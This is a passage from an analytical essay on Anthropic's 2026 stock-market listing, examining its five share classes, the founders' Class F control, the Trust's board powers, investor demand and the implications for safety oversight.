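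The windfall clause and protection for whistleblowers also work at an ordinary company. A company can commit by contract to give away profits without having special directors, and an engineer can report a danger to a state official no matter who elected the board. Internal auditors and risk committees, however, report to the directors. If those directors answer only to shareholders, they may go ahead with a profitable launch even after being accurately warned that it endangers people outside the company.

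Voluntary evaluators depend on the board in another way, since the managers who invited them can usually choose not to invite them back. Anthropic's trustees could make that harder by having the directors they elect insist that METR's access continue. METR could in turn give the trustees the technical advice that most of them lack, so they would not have to ask Amodei's staff for it.

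## Anthropic's stock market listing, autumn 2026

Anthropic's trustees can insist that the company keep its outside evaluators only as long as the trustees keep their power over its board. Anthropic rewrote the rules on that power in 2026, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. It filed confidentially with the US securities regulator on 1 June, and on 26 October it published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the prospectus for investors. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November.

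The first draft gave the founders no special share and left control with the Trust, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's comparison of the seven drafts. The biggest change came in a later draft, which added a single share, held jointly by the seven co-founders, with a fixed 50.1 percent of the vote on everything put to stockholders.

### Five classes of shares

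Anthropic now has five classes of common stock, only one of which was for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). In the table, "general vote" means any ordinary stockholder vote, including the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
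| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on a few special matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and a charitable fund | None on general matters | Yes |

Amazon and Google each held stock worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, but neither has a general vote. If either sells to an unrelated buyer, the shares generally convert to Class A, and the buyer can vote them. Amazon's stake is also capped at 12 percent, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

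Zvi explains that employees receive Class E shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Stock that goes to the charitable fund loses its vote, so Class E in effect restores the donor's vote, though only on the special matters.

The Trust fills four of the seven board seats. Class F and Class A shareholders vote together on the other three, and the founders can decide all three because their Class F shares carry a majority of the votes. Outside investors cannot fill any seat on their own, whereas Anthropic reserved one for its later investors when it was private.

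The board appoints the chief executive, and four votes are enough. The Trust's directors could therefore dismiss Dario Amodei even if the other three directors objected. Whether the dismissal would last depends on who can overrule the Trust.

### How four people can carry a vote

Founder LLC's members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. Benjamin Mann, another early employee, isn't a member, although the prospectus describes him as "often referred to as a co-founder".

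The founders also vote their own Class A shares. The Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO: Who owns the company and who really calls the shots?* lists holdings that add up to about 1.7 billion shares, including some stock options and, for Dario Amodei, shares he votes for others. Rijo reports that he votes the shares of two charities. Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу*, a Russian report on the filing, puts the founders' combined holding after the listing at about 22 percent of Class A. Class A shares carry 49.9 percent of the general vote, so this adds about 11 percentage points to the founders' total.

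| | General vote | Economic stake in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The Class F share, which any four founders direct | 50.1% | None |
| Four founders, with their own shares | About 56% | About 5–7% |
| All seven founders, with their own shares | About 61% | About 9–13% |

The higher figure for each economic stake is the founders' holdings as a proportion of the shares already issued, and the lower one adds to that total the shares that employees and others have a right to receive. At the offer price of $83, the seven founders' stock was worth about $141 billion, or about $20 billion each.

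The gap between votes and ownership will probably widen. Anthropic can issue any number of new Class A shares without reducing the founders' 50.1 percent of the general vote. If the founders also gave away 80 percent of their equity, as they have pledged, they would own 2 or 3 percent of the company and still have a majority of that vote.

If the founders are deadlocked, the Class F votes are split in the same proportion as the other shareholders' votes. For example, if one founder has left, the remaining six could split three against three over a merger. If 60 percent of the other votes favour the merger, Founder LLC casts 60 percent of its votes for it and 40 percent against, and the merger passes. The lawyer at Legal 500 admired this choice and said he would not have thought of giving the public the deciding vote. But the rule applies only in a deadlock, so if four founders outvote three,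 the four direct the whole 50.1 percent.

### Who can overrule the Trust

When Anthropic filed in June, the failsafe that let stockholders end the Trust was still mainly a protection for investors. Fortune (2026) reported that Jesse Fried, in a paper on mission guardians, considered Anthropic a better model than OpenAI because a supermajority of its investors had this power. While Anthropic was private, there were two ways to end the Trust. One required 85 percent of all voting stock, and the other required three groups of stockholders to agree.

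Class F changes who can use such a power. Even united, investors can't win a vote in which Class F counts for 50.1 percent unless the founders join them. The founders can't easily act alone either. If the old 85 percent threshold applied to the general vote, their 61 percent would leave them 24 points short, and they would need about three-fifths of everyone else's votes.

Zvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees overrule the trustees if they act together. The employees' Class E votes presumably help them do this, since those votes count on special matters and outside investors have no Class E votes. On that reading, the people the trustees are supposed to watch can now use what Fried called the "kill switch".

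OpenAI's staff and chief executive defeated the nonprofit's directors in November 2023 by threatening to leave. At Anthropic, the same alliance could win lawfully by voting, which is more orderly than a mass resignation and doesn't need a rival company to offer everyone jobs. A vote could also correct trustees who behave foolishly. But trustees who think the founders are taking too great a risk can expect to lose if the staff side with the founders.

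The way Anthropic distributes Class E might make its staff better judges than OpenAI's were. An employee who has pledged most of their stock to charity has less to lose from a delayed launch than the OpenAI engineer waiting for a share sale. The most generous employees also get the most Class E votes, and some of them probably joined because they were worried about AI. But they still work for the Amodeis, and may trust them more than they trust part-time trustees they have hardly met. They can also want a high share price, since it gives them more to donate.

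If the trustees and founders agree, almost no investor can stop them. That was already the Trust's strength on paper, and Class F has greatly increased it. The new arrangement protects Anthropic's mission from shareholders who want faster growth, but it offers much less protection if the founders change their minds about the mission.

### When the founders leave

Class F has no expiry date, but it ends once most of the co-founders are gone, and Class E ends with it. Zvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on, but he thinks this handover will come well after AI has reached the most dangerous stage Anthropic expects. If he is right about the timing, the founders will have more power than the Trust during the years for which Anthropic designed it.

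The board would then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, according to The Standard. With seven directors, shareholders would vote on only two or three seats in any year. Even a buyer who also acquired the Trust's powers would need two annual elections to replace a majority. Many companies once staggered directors' terms to slow hostile takeovers, but most large American companies now elect every director each year, which makes directors more responsive to shareholders.

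Anthropic has also planned for what happens if someone outside the Trust obtains the Class T share. The directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. That is a weak safeguard by itself, because a PBC's directors have wide discretion in balancing that purpose with profit, and the new holder would choose most of them.

### A controlled company

Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder can elect most of the directors, from some of its rules on board independence. Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust, not the founders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, although the Trust exists to provide independent oversight.

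Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chair of its board, on its nominations and governance committee. Companies usually keep executives off such committees so that they don't help choose their own supervisors. Amodei is also the chief executive's sister. The Trust still picks its own four directors, which limits the harm. A majority of the board is independent under Nasdaq's rules, as is everyone on the audit and pay committees.

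No founder sits on the safety and risk committee. Its two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both hold Trust seats, so the directors who look most closely at dangerous models owe their positions to the trustees. The committee is more independent of management than the nominating committee is.

### What Anthropic told investors

The prospectus warned investors that the structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times. Including long-term interests means that some decisions might never pay off for shareholders, whereas an ordinary Delaware board can defend an expensive precaution by arguing that it eventually will.

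It also warned that the interests of the Trust, Founder LLC and individual founders might differ from those of other shareholders. The structure could discourage a merger or takeover offer. If a bidder offered double the market price, the founders could vote the offer down even if every outside investor wanted to accept. Anthropic said the arrangement had no direct precedent among public companies.

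Anthropic's prospectus described the dangers of AI more starkly than the sacrifices the company might make for safety. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* quotes warnings that AI could help people make biological weapons and develop beyond the ability of "humans to understand and control". But Zvi found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most problems of controlling AI as routine, and plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety. He thought the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible.

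Anthropic also made clear that it would not slow frontier AI development alone. According to Zvi's summary of the prospectus, it regards everything in Amodei's September plan for pacing development, except the embedded evaluators, as useless unless other developers take part. Its business plan depends on using AI to develop better AI, and it says it would lose to its competitors if it did not.

On the day of the listing, Amodei made a promise that sounded stronger. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he said Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not bend to business or political pressure. The two statements can both be true, because a company can refuse to slow its research in general and still hold back a particular model.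 But the promise is hard to reconcile with the safety policy of February 2026, under which Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of safeguards unless it had a significant lead. The promise makes no exception for when Anthropic lacks such a lead, and it leaves Anthropic to decide when it is confident.

### Bills that a pause would not stop

Voting shares protect Anthropic from its shareholders but not from its suppliers. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. About $70 billion of that is due within 12 months. Zvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic must pay for most of its cloud computing even if it doesn't use it.

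If the board halted a new model for six months, the company would still have to pay its bills while losing the income the model would have earned. Google adds to this pressure because it can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, as Rijo reports. Amazon and Google have no general vote, but a supplier that can withhold money when sales fall short can still make a cautious board nervous. The Harvard chapter on "amoral drift" described this kind of influence before Anthropic listed.

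The listing also made it easier for Anthropic to afford a pause. The company had nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. With the proceeds of the share sale, it had more than three times what it owed its suppliers over the next year. It could survive a long delay to one model, and Amodei argued that its stronger finances strengthened its resolve.

### What investors did

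In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's duty to balance profit with a public benefit might lead some investors to discount the stock. On 10 November, the company set a price range of $70 to $78 and planned to sell 825 million shares. Demand was strong enough for it to sell 980 million at $83.

| | Price per share | Value of Anthropic, including shares promised to staff and others |
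|---|---|---|
| Top of the first range | $78 | About $1.4 trillion |
| Offer price, 18 November | $83 | About $1.5 trillion |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | About $2 trillion |
| First day's close | Just over $97 | Nearly $1.8 trillion |

The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most of any stock market listing, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX initially raised in June. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, adds that the banks had an option to buy another $12.2 billion of shares. Six technology companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's parent Alphabet, bought a further $26 billion of stock privately. Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of the offering for ordinary savers, according to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*.

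The shares closed 17 percent above the offer price on a day when American indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). At the closing price, the buyers' shares were worth about $14 billion more than they had paid. Morningstar estimated a fair value of $92 a share, below the first day's close, while Melius Research set a two-year target of $155.

Anthropic clearly passes the third of the four tests, which is whether a scheme can still raise the capital it needs. Investors knew that they could not elect even one director on their own and that the company might sacrifice their returns, yet they paid more than Anthropic had first asked. That counts against the view that no one would provide funding at this scale to a developer with strong guardians.

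But we can't tell from the price whether investors demanded a discount for Anthropic's governance, because we don't know what the same company would have been worth with ordinary governance. Early October's talk of a $2 trillion valuation had faded by the time of the offer, but investors had also become more doubtful about AI spending in general. Investors may also have expected Anthropic to behave like any other fast-growing company, in which case they would have paid full price despite the prospectus's warnings about sacrifice.

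Investors also bought shares in a company where the founders, who had built the business, could resist the trustees with the employees' help. The first draft had proposed a company that the trustees alone controlled. Some investors may have found the founders' power reassuring after what happened at OpenAI. The listing is therefore good evidence that investors will accept a trust combined with founder control, but weaker evidence that they would accept a trust that has the final say.

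The sale also changed the employees' position. Most existing holders have to wait up to 180 days before selling all their shares, and the founders up to 365, but other employees could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day. Employees can now see every day how the board's decisions affect their savings. But those who have sold shares have less to lose if the price falls, so they can criticise the company without risking everything they have earned.

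### A cheaper ticket to court

The listing made it far easier to qualify to sue Anthropic's directors for neglecting its public benefit. Plaintiffs now need only $2 million worth of shares between them, instead of 2 percent of the company's shares, which were worth about $22 billion at the offer price. At that price, 200 people with $10,000 each, or about 24,000 shares in total, could have reached the threshold together.

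So a pension fund or a group of worried citizens can now bring a case that only the largest investors could bring before. They would still probably lose, because a board that read a safety report and launched anyway would usually meet Delaware's lenient standard. But a suit that got past the early stages could force the company to hand over documents, and Musk's failed case against OpenAI showed how much a trial can reveal.

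Shareholders who want more profit can use the same threshold. They could argue that the directors ignored their financial interests by delaying a model, but the same lenient standard would protect the board. The change in the threshold makes it easier for both sides to challenge directors, but doesn't make either side much more likely to win.

According to Moran, a coalition of advocacy groups is already suing Anthropic and other AI developers, alleging that the companies knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Such plaintiffs don't need to own shares, and they can argue about the danger to themselves instead of how the directors balanced their duties.

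### Should the founders have so much power?

Anthropic says that its seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The best argument for this is that they left OpenAI together, have stayed united for more than five years, and risked a great deal by refusing the Pentagon. They also know the technology better than most of the trustees do. A trust can drift as its members change, and by 2026 only one of the five original trustees remained. An investor who bought enough ordinary shares to elect directors might not care about safety, or might act for a hostile government.

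Dividing the power among seven people is also safer than giving it to one. SpaceX's June listing concentrated control in Musk. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has about 61 percent of the votes with less than 14 percent of the equity, nearly the same proportions as Anthropic's founders combined. But Zuckerberg can elect Meta's whole board, while Anthropic's founders choose only three of seven directors and must persuade each other first. A closer parallel for the Trust is the New York Times Company, where the Sulzberger family controls a class of stock that elects most of the directors, to protect the newspaper's independence.

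The objection to Class F is that the founders also manage the company, so it gives them more power against the guardians who are supposed to restrain them when money, pride or rivalry affects their judgment. Seven friends who have worked together for years may not be a strong check on one another. Protos complained that public shareholders had to take the founders' fitness on faith because their votes could not change it. Meta's shareholders pressed the company about children's safety for years before its settlement, so outside investors can be right about a danger that a founder dismisses.

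Anthropic at least set the terms before it sold any shares to the public, so investors who disliked the terms could refuse to buy. Legal 500 contrasts this with the internet company Cloudflare, whose founders face a lawsuit for trying to strengthen their control seven years after its listing. Meta also faces a suit over a plan to preserve Zuckerberg's control.

*Extreme Governance* (2010), by Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick, examined American companies with two classes of stock, which give some shareholders more votes than their money would otherwise buy. It found that companies tended to be worth more when insiders had a larger claim on the profits, and less when insiders had more of the votes. Class F looks bad by that measure, because it carries half the votes and no claim on profits.

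The problem seems to get worse with time. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, found that companies with unequal votes start out worth more than similar companies with equal votes but lose that advantage in the years after listing. A plausible reason is that a founder's vision is most valuable early on, while the harm from being unable to remove the founder grows. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then a commissioner at the market regulator, compared 157 such listings and found that, seven or more years after listing, companies with permanent unequal votes traded at a significant discount to those that had set an end date. Class F falls between the two, because it ends when most of the founders leave but has no fixed end date.

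These are averages for companies that chose their own structures, so we can't use them to predict what Class F will do to Anthropic. They also measure value to shareholders, and Anthropic's structure is partly meant to let the company give up some of that value. A study of share prices would record the same loss, and count it as a failure of governance, whether the founders gave up $50 billion to avoid a catastrophe or wasted it on a pointless project. The public shareholders could not remove them in either case.
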